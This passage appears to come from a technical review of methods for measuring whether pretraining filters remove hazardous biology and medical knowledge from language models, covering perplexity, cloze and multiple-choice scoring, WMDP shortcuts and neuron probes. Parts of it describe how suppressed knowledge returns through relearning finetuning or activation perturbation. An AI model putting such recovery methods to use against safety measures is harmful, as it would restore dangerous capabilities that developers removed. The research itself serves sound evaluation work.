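Prins and colleagues define a token's perplexity as $1/p$ and add up the differences without taking logarithms, to make spikes stand out. If a pivotal word falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.01, its perplexity changes by 98, but if a rare word elsewhere in the sentence goes from 0.001 to 0.002, its perplexity changes by 500. With logarithms, the changes would be 3.91 and 0.69 nats, so the pivotal word would dominate. This problem may have affected the sanity check, where the one real word should have accounted for nearly all of the total. Its adjusted share peaked at about 0.6, and the researchers suspect that fluctuations on the very rare nonsense words inflated the total.

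Changing the pivotal word should sometimes change the probability of the later words too. A model should give "so open a window" a higher probability after "the gas is toxic" than after "the gas is harmless". For safety pairs, it seems best to report the difference in nats separately for the pivotal word and the later words.

### Hazards and warnings

Text that describes a hazard and text that warns of it use mostly the same words. For example, replacing "avoid" with "try" can turn a 100-token warning about mixing bleach and vinegar into a recommendation. Suppose a model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.30 and "try" 0.02, and predicts everything else equally well in both versions. It favours "avoid" by a factor of 15, but averaged over the passage the difference is only about 0.027 nats per token, so the perplexities differ by less than 3%.

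Descriptions of the reaction and warnings about it also share facts. A model trained only on the descriptions will predict much of a warning, so low perplexity on warnings is weak evidence that the model learned from warnings. A larger gap in perplexity may only reflect a difference in format.

Some models have also handled negation poorly. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. For prompts such as "A robin is a", BERT always gave the true category a higher probability than a false one. It still preferred that category every time the prompt was negated, as in "A robin is not a", where choosing it makes the sentence false. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that later models also tended to produce similar outputs with and without negation, and that the larger ones were less sensitive to it.

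Some evidence suggests that perplexity does respond to negation. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021) compared scientific sentences about COVID with negated versions and found an average absolute difference in perplexity of 122. The largest difference was 2,800, so a few extreme sentences may account for much of that average, and an absolute difference doesn't show which version had lower perplexity. When the researchers added negated sentences to their fact-checking test, accuracy fell by almost 14%, though their method still did better than the strongest alternative they tried. All of these models are old, so a tester should check negation on the model at hand.

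*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that finetuning (further training on a smaller set of documents) on text that flags a claim as false makes models treat the claim as true. If pretraining has the same effect, a page debunking the idea that vinegar makes bleach safer could teach that idea, and the model's perplexity on the page would be low whether it had learned the idea or the correction. Pretraining may well be different. A commenter in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong suggested that it is, because models firmly believe in true events that would have seemed implausible beforehand.

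### Memorised text and usable facts

A low average can hide missing facts, but a model can also predict the fact tokens themselves almost perfectly and still be unable to use the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies, finetuned it on questions about half of the people, and asked it about the other half.

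The model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but it answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, the score rose to 96.6%. With different wording but no shuffling, it was 41%.

The model seems to have learned the wrong association. In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birth date, city and university, so the model can predict it from that whole sequence without linking it to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. Linear probes supported this. With one biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the words just before it, whereas with five varied biographies it could do so almost perfectly from near the start. The model trained on single biographies also recalled the birth date, which came straight after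 the name, better than any other fact, at 33%.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues studied the same question in a more realistic setting. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints and training data, and inserted passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. They then tracked the log-probability of a target phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one that paraphrased it, and one that required combining several sentences of the passage.

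Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability of the test sentences, most for copied sentences and least for combined ones, but the gain faded as training went on. Ten identical copies produced larger gains than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two gains were about equal by the end of the measurements. When the model was trained on paraphrases, the gap between copied and reworded test sentences almost disappeared. A developer who adds safety text to a corpus should therefore vary its wording and wait some time after the last exposure before testing.

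Later work suggests that models can learn to use memorised facts more readily than Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment implies. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught pretrained models invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless symbol and an answer. They then finetuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts. In their main example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised 100 facts for each relation, such as who someone's mother was. Before finetuning, it answered 36% of test prompts correctly. One pass over 50 of the facts, with a single wording of the question, raised accuracy to 76% on facts left out of the finetuning. More thorough memorisation made the finetuning work better.

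The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues started with models that already handled language well, and in their training text only the symbol separated the name from the answer, so the model could not rely on a longer sequence instead. For hazardous knowledge, their result means that a model's failure to answer questions is weak evidence of safety. If training on unfiltered text left the facts in the model's memory, a small amount of finetuning may make them usable. Wu and colleagues also warn about malicious uses of memorised data.

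*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured the gap in much larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions, such as "Where did Oasis play its first show?" and "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, they still could not recall 11–12%.

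Recall failed more often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively. Wording made no significant difference, unlike in the biography experiment, perhaps because Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere on the web in many forms. The encoding figures may be somewhat high because these models had all been through post-training and a long passage can make an answer easier to guess.

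Domain perplexity resembles Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding because both give the model the original text up to each word. Low loss on a fact token is therefore better evidence that the model has stored the fact than that it could produce the fact when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such facts by supplying the first token of the answer and letting the model produce the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type, since a cue that narrows the options could help a model that is only guessing.

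## Scoring answers by their likelihood

A question with an answer key tests recall more directly than perplexity does, because researchers can mark each answer right or wrong. But a base model may not answer the question, so researchers usually supply the possible answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability.

### Multiple choice and cloze

In multiple-choice scoring, the prompt contains the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the probabilities are 0.20, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, with the other 0.20 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the answer is B. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

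To choose the right letter, a model has to know the fact and also connect the right option to its label, which small models often can't do without practice. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on 122,000 practice questions, mostly about short reading passages. The models answered 23% of similar held-out questions correctly before the practice and 66% afterwards. Much of that gain probably came from learning the format, so the 23% score is a poor guide to what the models knew.

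Cloze scoring avoids the letters. The prompt contains only the question $q$, and the researcher appends each candidate answer in turn. For an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, the length-normalised score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Since $e^{-s(a)}$ is the perplexity of the answer given the question, this is the same as choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity.

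The division by $n$ can change the result. Suppose the question is "What makes bread dough rise?" and a model gives two candidates these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability of each token | Sum of logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| carbon dioxide from yeast | 0.04, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | −4.75 | −1.19 |

"Salt" has the highest sum, mainly because it is short. Each additional token can only lower the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage however natural they are. The correct answer has the highest average.

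Normalisation can also overcorrect. Suppose a third candidate, "hot air from the top of the oven", has a probability of 0.01 for its first token and 0.8 for each of the other seven. Its average log-probability is −0.77 because most of its words are easy to guess once the phrase has begun. It therefore scores higher than the correct answer, although the model gave the whole phrase a much lower probability. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens doesn't solve this problem. One remedy is to subtract the score that each answer gets after a neutral prompt with no question in it, so that fluency alone doesn't raise an answer's score.

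When filtering lowers the probability of all medical words, cloze scores change less than domain perplexity does. The four candidate answers to a medical question usually all contain medical words, so the general penalty mostly cancels out. The score then mainly reflects how the model ranks one medical answer against another, which is closer to what the researcher wants to know.

However, the format doesn't suit every question. The answer "all of the above" makes no sense if the model isn't shown the other options, and neither does a question that asks which of several options is the most serious.

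### The filtered biology models

O'Brien and colleagues used both formats to measure what their filter had removed. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of a mix that was half web pages and the rest mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. They trained only long enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on their main test, and used the rest of their budget for filtered versions.

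Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second stage, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared some of them, so the filter deleted only 5.0% of that stage's documents.

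The researchers chose to risk deleting too much rather than too little. On labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of those on the target subject, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. So even the weak filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology in the first stage.

The labelled papers also include the sources of the test's questions, so the filter was well matched to this test. It might have less effect on related knowledge that other papers cover. Checking this would require a second test written from separate sources.

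### A test that models can partly pass without the questions

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. They are meant to test knowledge that is close to what a dangerous project would require but not dangerous in itself. A model's score is therefore a proxy, and doesn't show whether the model could help someone carry out such a project, which would take many other abilities.

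Some of the questions can also be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three large models shown the options without the questions scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%.

For example, someone writing a question about bleach might offer the options "It stains", "It evaporates", "It is too expensive" and "It reacts with ammonia in some glass cleaners and releases a gas that irritates the lungs". The last is much longer because the writer had to make it accurate. It is also the only option that contains a specific true statement about chemistry, so a model that knows the chemistry could choose it even without the question.

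To reduce the problem, the researchers made two smaller tests. For the robust subset, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the cloze subset, they removed 197 questions that a language model had identified as unworkable without visible options, leaving 1,076.

The robust subset still contains some shortcuts. The three models' scores on the full test imply that they got 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% of the remaining 868 questions right without seeing the questions themselves. A different model might do somewhat better, because the selection removed only questions that all three got right, including by luck. A score of 33% on the robust subset is therefore weak evidence of any knowledge, even though it is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

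### What the filter removed

The results were as follows, with 25% as chance throughout:

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 robust | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The scores on the robust subset differ by up to 0.7 points between the paper's tables, which is too little to affect the comparison.

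Filtering hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strongly filtered one 43.2% and the weakly filtered one 44.8%. The average over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. With MMLU as the retain domain, the strong filter's target-specific loss is 8.5 − 1.7 = 6.8 points on the robust questions and 11.9 − 1.7 = 10.2 points on the cloze questions. MMLU includes some biology, so the subtraction may slightly understate the effect.

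Both filtered models scored at chance on the cloze subset. With 1,076 questions, guessing would score within about 2.6 points of 25% in 95% of cases, and both models' scores fall within that range. Both models scored clearly above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. The same models therefore appear to have partial knowledge of the subject when tested with multiple-choice questions, but none when tested with cloze questions.

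The remaining shortcuts could explain most of this. The strongly filtered model's 34.7% is barely above the 33.5% that the best of the three large models scored without the questions. Giving the filtered models only the options would test this directly. If they still scored about 34%, their scores would be no evidence that they had any of the tested knowledge.

However, the filtered models may have kept some knowledge that cloze scoring missed. Recognising the right option in a list is easier than ranking it highest when each answer appears alone, and even models with more knowledge score poorly on the cloze subset. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models of similar size. The best cloze score was 49.8%, from a model that answered 69.6% of the full multiple-choice test correctly. Gemma 3 4B beat their unfiltered model by about nine points on the robust questions (52.4% to 43.2%),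 but both scored about 36% on the cloze questions. Either cloze scoring misses some of Gemma's knowledge, or Gemma is better at exploiting visible options. Because the gap between chance and the best scores is so small, a model could retain a little knowledge and still be indistinguishable from one that guesses.

The strong filter lowered accuracy on the questions with shortcuts by 24 points, much more than on the robust questions. If models had answered them only by picking the longest or most careful-sounding option, removing biology papers from the training data should have made little difference. Knowledge evidently helped, perhaps because some correct options are recognisably true on their own. Dropping these questions makes it harder to score well by using shortcuts, but it also removes some of the questions on which the filter had its largest effect.

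### Measuring a drop against the right floor

A raw drop in accuracy is hard to compare between tests, so some researchers express it as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. With $a_u$ for the unfiltered model's accuracy, $a_f$ for the filtered model's and $c$ for the floor, the relative reduction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{a_f - c}{a_u - c}$$

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Their main result was that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while useful abilities survived. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a fall from 34% to 31% would be a reduction of one third by this measure. If the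 unfiltered model is only slightly better than chance, a handful of questions can change the percentage substantially.

$R$ is also sensitive to the floor. For O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the robust questions, $R$ is 47% with a floor of 25%, but 88% with a floor of 33.5%, the best score without the questions. The filter may therefore have removed about half of the measurable knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on how well a model with none of that knowledge could score.

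Harmless questions can raise the floor too. The researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to remove unwanted knowledge from finished models, reviewed 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber, a companion test about cybersecurity. They judged that 20 of them tested nothing dangerous. One, for example, asked which command changes a file's permissions. Their model answered 58% of the full test correctly at the start. If it fell to chance on the 108 dangerous questions and still got 58% of the others right, its score would be

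$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

If the model could answer all 20 harmless questions, the floor would be about 37%. A method that lowered the score to 25% would have removed harmless knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. The strong biology filter may have done this too, since the cloze score was at chance and the filter's list of terms matched many unrelated documents.

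Some related research doesn't include these calculations. Anthropic has also developed GRAM, a method for controlling access to dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), but evaluated it on how well models predict the next token rather than on real tasks. Its results therefore belong with the domain losses in the earlier sections and cannot be converted directly into a number of questions answered.

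### Ignorance or poor elicitation

O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of drawing out knowledge that their tests might have missed.

The simplest method was to put 16 held-out questions with their answers in the prompt as examples. The examples clarify the format and subject, which should help a model that has the facts but misunderstands the task. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered model given the same examples, and their cloze scores were especially hard to raise.

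Models treated with circuit breaking scored even lower on this test. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal states when the model processes hazardous text. The score with examples alone would suggest that circuit breaking removes more knowledge than filtering.

In a more invasive attempt, the researchers searched for a small disturbance to a model's internal states that made the model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied it during the test. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but left their cloze scores low. If the disturbance had made hidden facts accessible, both scores should have risen. The researchers suspect that it instead improved the models' general technique for multiple-choice questions.

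### Practice on the format

Filtering might also have removed many biology exam questions, if the documents containing them often include two or more of the listed terms. The filtered models could then do worse just because they saw fewer exam questions in training.

To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set. They first removed any documents that their list of terms flagged, so that this training wouldn't teach the missing biology. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about two points, so the gap stayed at just under ten points.

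This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. The gains were small probably because both models already had plenty of practice. The second stage of their training included over 28 million documents from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions in many formats. Rathi and Radford's models had no such practice in pretraining and gained 43 points on held-out practice questions. A tester who finds a low score in a base model should therefore look at its training data before deciding whether this check is necessary.

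The practice also made both models 8 to 10 points better at predicting the last word of a passage and 2 to 3 points worse on MMLU, even though the practice questions came from MMLU's own training set. Extra training can change a model's abilities as well as reveal what it already knows, so the comparison is fair only because the unfiltered model received the same training.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

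O'Brien and colleagues also measured relearning speed, using test scores instead of loss. A model should recover knowledge that is only suppressed faster than it could learn the same facts from scratch.

The researchers trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats. All the scores rose, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's original score. The models treated with circuit breaking returned to that original score after a small amount of training. They therefore still had the knowledge despite their very low scores on the earlier tests, as did the unlearned models in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

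Some of the filtered models' recovery must be new learning, because the papers contain many of the answers. The experiment can't separate new learning from the return of old knowledge. A cleaner design would train on some facts and test on others that don't follow from them. If the facts left out of training also came back, they must have been in the model already.

The researchers ran something close to this when they trained the models on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biological threats. Such text can teach very few of the tested facts, so any large rise in the score must come from knowledge the model already had. The models treated with circuit breaking still recovered quickly, but the filtered models didn't improve. This seems like the strongest evidence in the study that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, and it doesn't depend on how much new biology a model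 can learn from a given number of tokens.

An attacker might still recover the knowledge even if the model relearns it slowly. The researchers note that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms, and that someone able to train a model for a short time could probably train it for longer. They also tested only the attacks they could think of, so the resistance they measured is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed sooner.

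### When false documents raise the score

One of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments had an unexpected result. They reasoned that if removing true information lowers a model's score, adding false information might lower it further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on biological threats in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would be unlikely to notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly introduced ideas from high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the second stage of training for filtered models.

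The deliberately false papers slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them, so they apparently made the models better at a test of true facts.

The researchers offer two explanations. The rewritten papers kept the vocabulary of biology and its usual associations, which may have made the models better at picking the plausible option without teaching them the answers. The papers were also rewritten separately, with nothing to keep their errors consistent, so they may not have taught the models any coherent false belief. For example, if bleach and ammonia are said to produce nitrogen on one page and oxygen on another, training on both pages does little to make a model rate either claim as more likely than the truth.

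Another possibility is that the false papers taught the models a few true facts. For the subtler version, Claude was told to leave common knowledge unchanged, and it may also have missed some of the advanced material. O'Brien and colleagues say that false information can't teach correct facts if the rewriting is done properly, but checking this across more than 24,000 papers would take a lot of work.

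If the first explanation is right, a filtered model's low score in the main result could come partly from unfamiliar words and partly from missing facts. The model has seen much less of the field's vocabulary, so it may assign similarly low likelihoods to all four options. A researcher could test this by giving a filtered model harmless text with the same vocabulary, such as a glossary without the tested facts, and measuring how far its score rises.

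### Medical questions and free answers

Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiment adds a format in which the model must write the answer itself. They tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models in three ways.

The multiple-choice questions came from Indian medical entrance exams, clinical cases in the United States medical licensing exam, and the medical subjects in MMLU. The models had already been trained on the practice questions described above. The near-chance scores mentioned earlier were on the first two sets. Token filtering lowered scores on the licensing exam and medical MMLU more than document filtering did, without a larger drop in the control subjects. Biology scores fell slightly under token filtering, while scores in other sciences and the humanities did not.

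The researchers also ran a cloze test on the base models, without any practice, and found much the same pattern. The filtered models were around chance on medicine and generally matched the unfiltered model elsewhere. The lettered format depends on how well a model handles letters and the cloze format on how fluent each answer is, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artefact. The researchers counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice but don't say whether they averaged the loss over tokens, which could matter when the options differ a lot in length.

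For the free-response test, the researchers trained the models on 460,000 chat examples and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply for relevance, coherence and correctness. As a control, the researchers also gave the models general instructions unrelated to medicine. The filtered models did almost as well as the baseline on these, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

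On the health questions, the token-filtered models did far worse than the baseline, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. In the text, relevance and coherence fall by a factor of 4 and correctness by a factor of 10. In the figure caption, the factors are 3 and up to 20. Ratios like these are unstable when the lower score is close to zero. If a baseline answered 40% of questions correctly, a filtered model that answered 4% correctly would be 10 times worse and one that answered 2% correctly would be 20 times worse, although the two filtered models differ by only two percentage points. Concluding that correct answers became rare is safer than relying on either factor. Document filtering had a smaller effect on all three measures.

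The replies are more informative than the scores. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also named food but listed the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described a sore throat and a runny nose, while all three filtered models talked about low temperatures.

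## How linear and sparse probes are built

Perplexity, likelihood scores and written answers all measure a model's output. A probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations, so it can detect distinctions that never appear in the answers, such as the one between medical and other tokens in Rathi and Radford's filtered models. But because the probe learns from labelled examples, a high score may reflect what it learned from them rather than what the model learned in pretraining.

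### Activations and layers

A Transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP computes a larger set of intermediate values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and adds a combination of the results to the residual stream.

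In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the sparse probes described below. They use "neuron" only for an intermediate value in the MLP, taken after the nonlinear function. The largest model they studied, Pythia 6.9B, has 32 layers with 16,384 neurons each, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

The difference between neurons and the residual stream matters when a probe may use only a few units. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to correspond to concepts. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because one could in principle rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match and get the same predictions. There is therefore little reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of its 4,096 numbers.

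### The linear probe

Let $h$ be the vector of activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For example, with three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and $b = 0.2$, the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

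A still simpler method needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation vector of the unsafe examples, subtracts the average of the safe ones, and uses the result as $w$. (Research on refusal uses the same subtraction to find a refusal direction.)

Negative examples largely determine what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the other names in the dataset all belong to non-politicians, the probe can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for political content in general. If the negatives are random words, the probe may just detect people. A probe that learns to separate dangerous cleaning advice from cake recipes may just detect cleaning products, so safe advice about the same products makes better negatives.

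A neuron can score highly for one feature while also responding to others that are rare among the negatives. One neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 score (defined below) above 0.95 when the negatives were mostly random tokens. In the raw counts, however, titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score.

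The labels may also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had three large language models relabel 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar test, and the models' majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. Label errors lower a good probe's measured score and can train a probe to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

Next, the researcher chooses a token and a layer. The vector at each token depends only on the text up to that point. Of the instructions "Rinse the bleach away before you add vinegar" and "Add vinegar before you rinse the bleach away", only the first is safe. But after the first four words of that instruction, the model hasn't yet processed "vinegar", so no probe at that point could detect whether the full sentence will be safe. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the last token of each text.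 Ending every text with the same token, such as a full stop, helps prevent the final word from revealing the label.

The alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens. This catches a signal wherever it occurs, but makes the result less specific. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on averaged activations can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French text from one that responds to French nouns.

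Researchers usually pick a layer by training a probe on each one and comparing the probes on a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. They then compute the final score on a separate test set. Gurnee and colleagues instead reported the best score over all layers on the held-out data, which is slightly optimistic because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. All rewordings of a passage should go into the same set. Otherwise the probe can classify a test passage correctly just because it was trained on a near-copy.

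Two measures of a probe's score are common:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the probe flags).

F1 depends heavily on how common the positives are. A probe that flags 90% of unsafe passages and 5% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.92 when half of the passages are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, most of its flags are false alarms and F1 falls to 0.26, while the AUROC stays the same. The baseline for F1 also changes, since flagging every passage gives 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.02 when 1% are unsafe.

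### Choosing the k units

A sparse probe has the same formula, with the added condition that at most $k$ of the weights differ from zero:

$$\lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

The hard part of building a sparse probe is choosing which $k$ neurons to use. A layer with 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million pairs of neurons and roughly $10^{29}$ sets of eight, so trying every set is feasible only for the smallest values of $k$. Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster selection methods on more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word, in seven Pythia models.

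The simplest way to choose neurons for a sparse probe is to score each one by how much its average activation differs between the two classes. This mean difference ignores how much the neuron varies within each class. Suppose one neuron averages 5 on unsafe text and 3 on safe text, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class, and another averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The method ranks the first higher, although the second separates the classes far better. The F-statistic corrects this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and can detect relationships that a difference in averages would miss.

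These three methods score every neuron by itself, so they may select several that carry the same information. Two others consider neurons jointly. One trains a dense probe with an $L_1$ penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. The other, optimal sparse probing, uses a search algorithm that can prove it has found the best set, if it has enough time. Whatever the method, the researchers then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. The average F1 scores on held-out data were as follows:

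| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| $L_1$ penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

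The choice of method makes little difference, though the joint methods do slightly better at larger $k$, probably because they avoid redundant neurons. The optimal search often hit its one-minute limit, so many of its sets were not proven optimal. The methods were also not fully independent, because the researchers had first narrowed each layer to the neurons with the largest mean differences (1,024, or 50 for the optimal search).

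The random neurons are the more important comparison for interpreting a probing result. Eight of them reach an F1 of 0.755, so a sparse probe that scores 0.75 may have picked neurons no more informative than random ones. The description of the procedure implies that the random neurons came from the same shortlist of 1,024. If so, a random choice made without the shortlist would do somewhat worse.

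### Plotting the score against k

A score at one value of $k$ doesn't show how the model stores a feature, so Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for a range of values from 256 down to 1. They used a sixth method, adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats with ever fewer. Three invented features illustrate the shapes that can result:

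| Accuracy at | One dedicated neuron | A few neurons together | Spread over many |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 93% | 68% | 55% |
| k = 4 | 94% | 91% | 61% |
| k = 32 | 94% | 93% | 73% |
| k = 256 | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| k = 1,024 | 95% | 94% | 90% |

A dense probe performs about equally well on all three features. The first curve is flat almost from the start, the second rises steeply and then levels off, and the third keeps climbing. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of the third kind when looking for neurons that respond to false statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about $k = 1{,}024$, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe had detected a diffuse pattern associated with unexpected words rather than a representation of falsehood. A safety probe with a similar curve would also be suspect, because dangerous advice is likewise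 less common in ordinary text than safe advice.

The middle curve is ambiguous. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. Those other phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

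The other possible cause is that the feature combines simpler ones. A model may have a neuron for each sport but none for athletes in general, so a probe for athletes would need several neurons. Only one of these is active for each athlete, whereas neurons in superposition are active together. A researcher can therefore tell the two cases apart by checking which neurons fire on the same input. That check fails if the feature requires several properties at once. A probe for living female footballers might use separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, which would all fire together. "Dangerous mixture" could easily be such a feature, built from "bleach" and "acid", and the model might never combine the two into a judgement about danger.

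A probe also can't show that the model uses the neurons the probe selects. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues set single neurons to zero and measured the loss. In a model with 70 million parameters, zeroing one neuron that responded to French raised the loss on French text by 8% and had almost no effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. When they zeroed neurons that predicted facts about people, such as occupation, the model's ability to state those facts barely changed.

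### Sparse autoencoder features

If neurons respond to several unrelated things, they may be the wrong units for a sparse probe. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better ones. It is a small separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = \sigma_{\text{J}}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

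Here $z$ holds the feature values and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation vector. In one common version, $\sigma_{\text{J}}$ leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, plus a penalty for each active feature. Every feature is a weighted sum of activations followed by a threshold, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. A researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

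Rathi and Radford used such features to label the medical tokens from which they trained their filter, and report that this worked better than supervised methods. In two large comparisons, however, probes did worse with these features as inputs than with raw activations.

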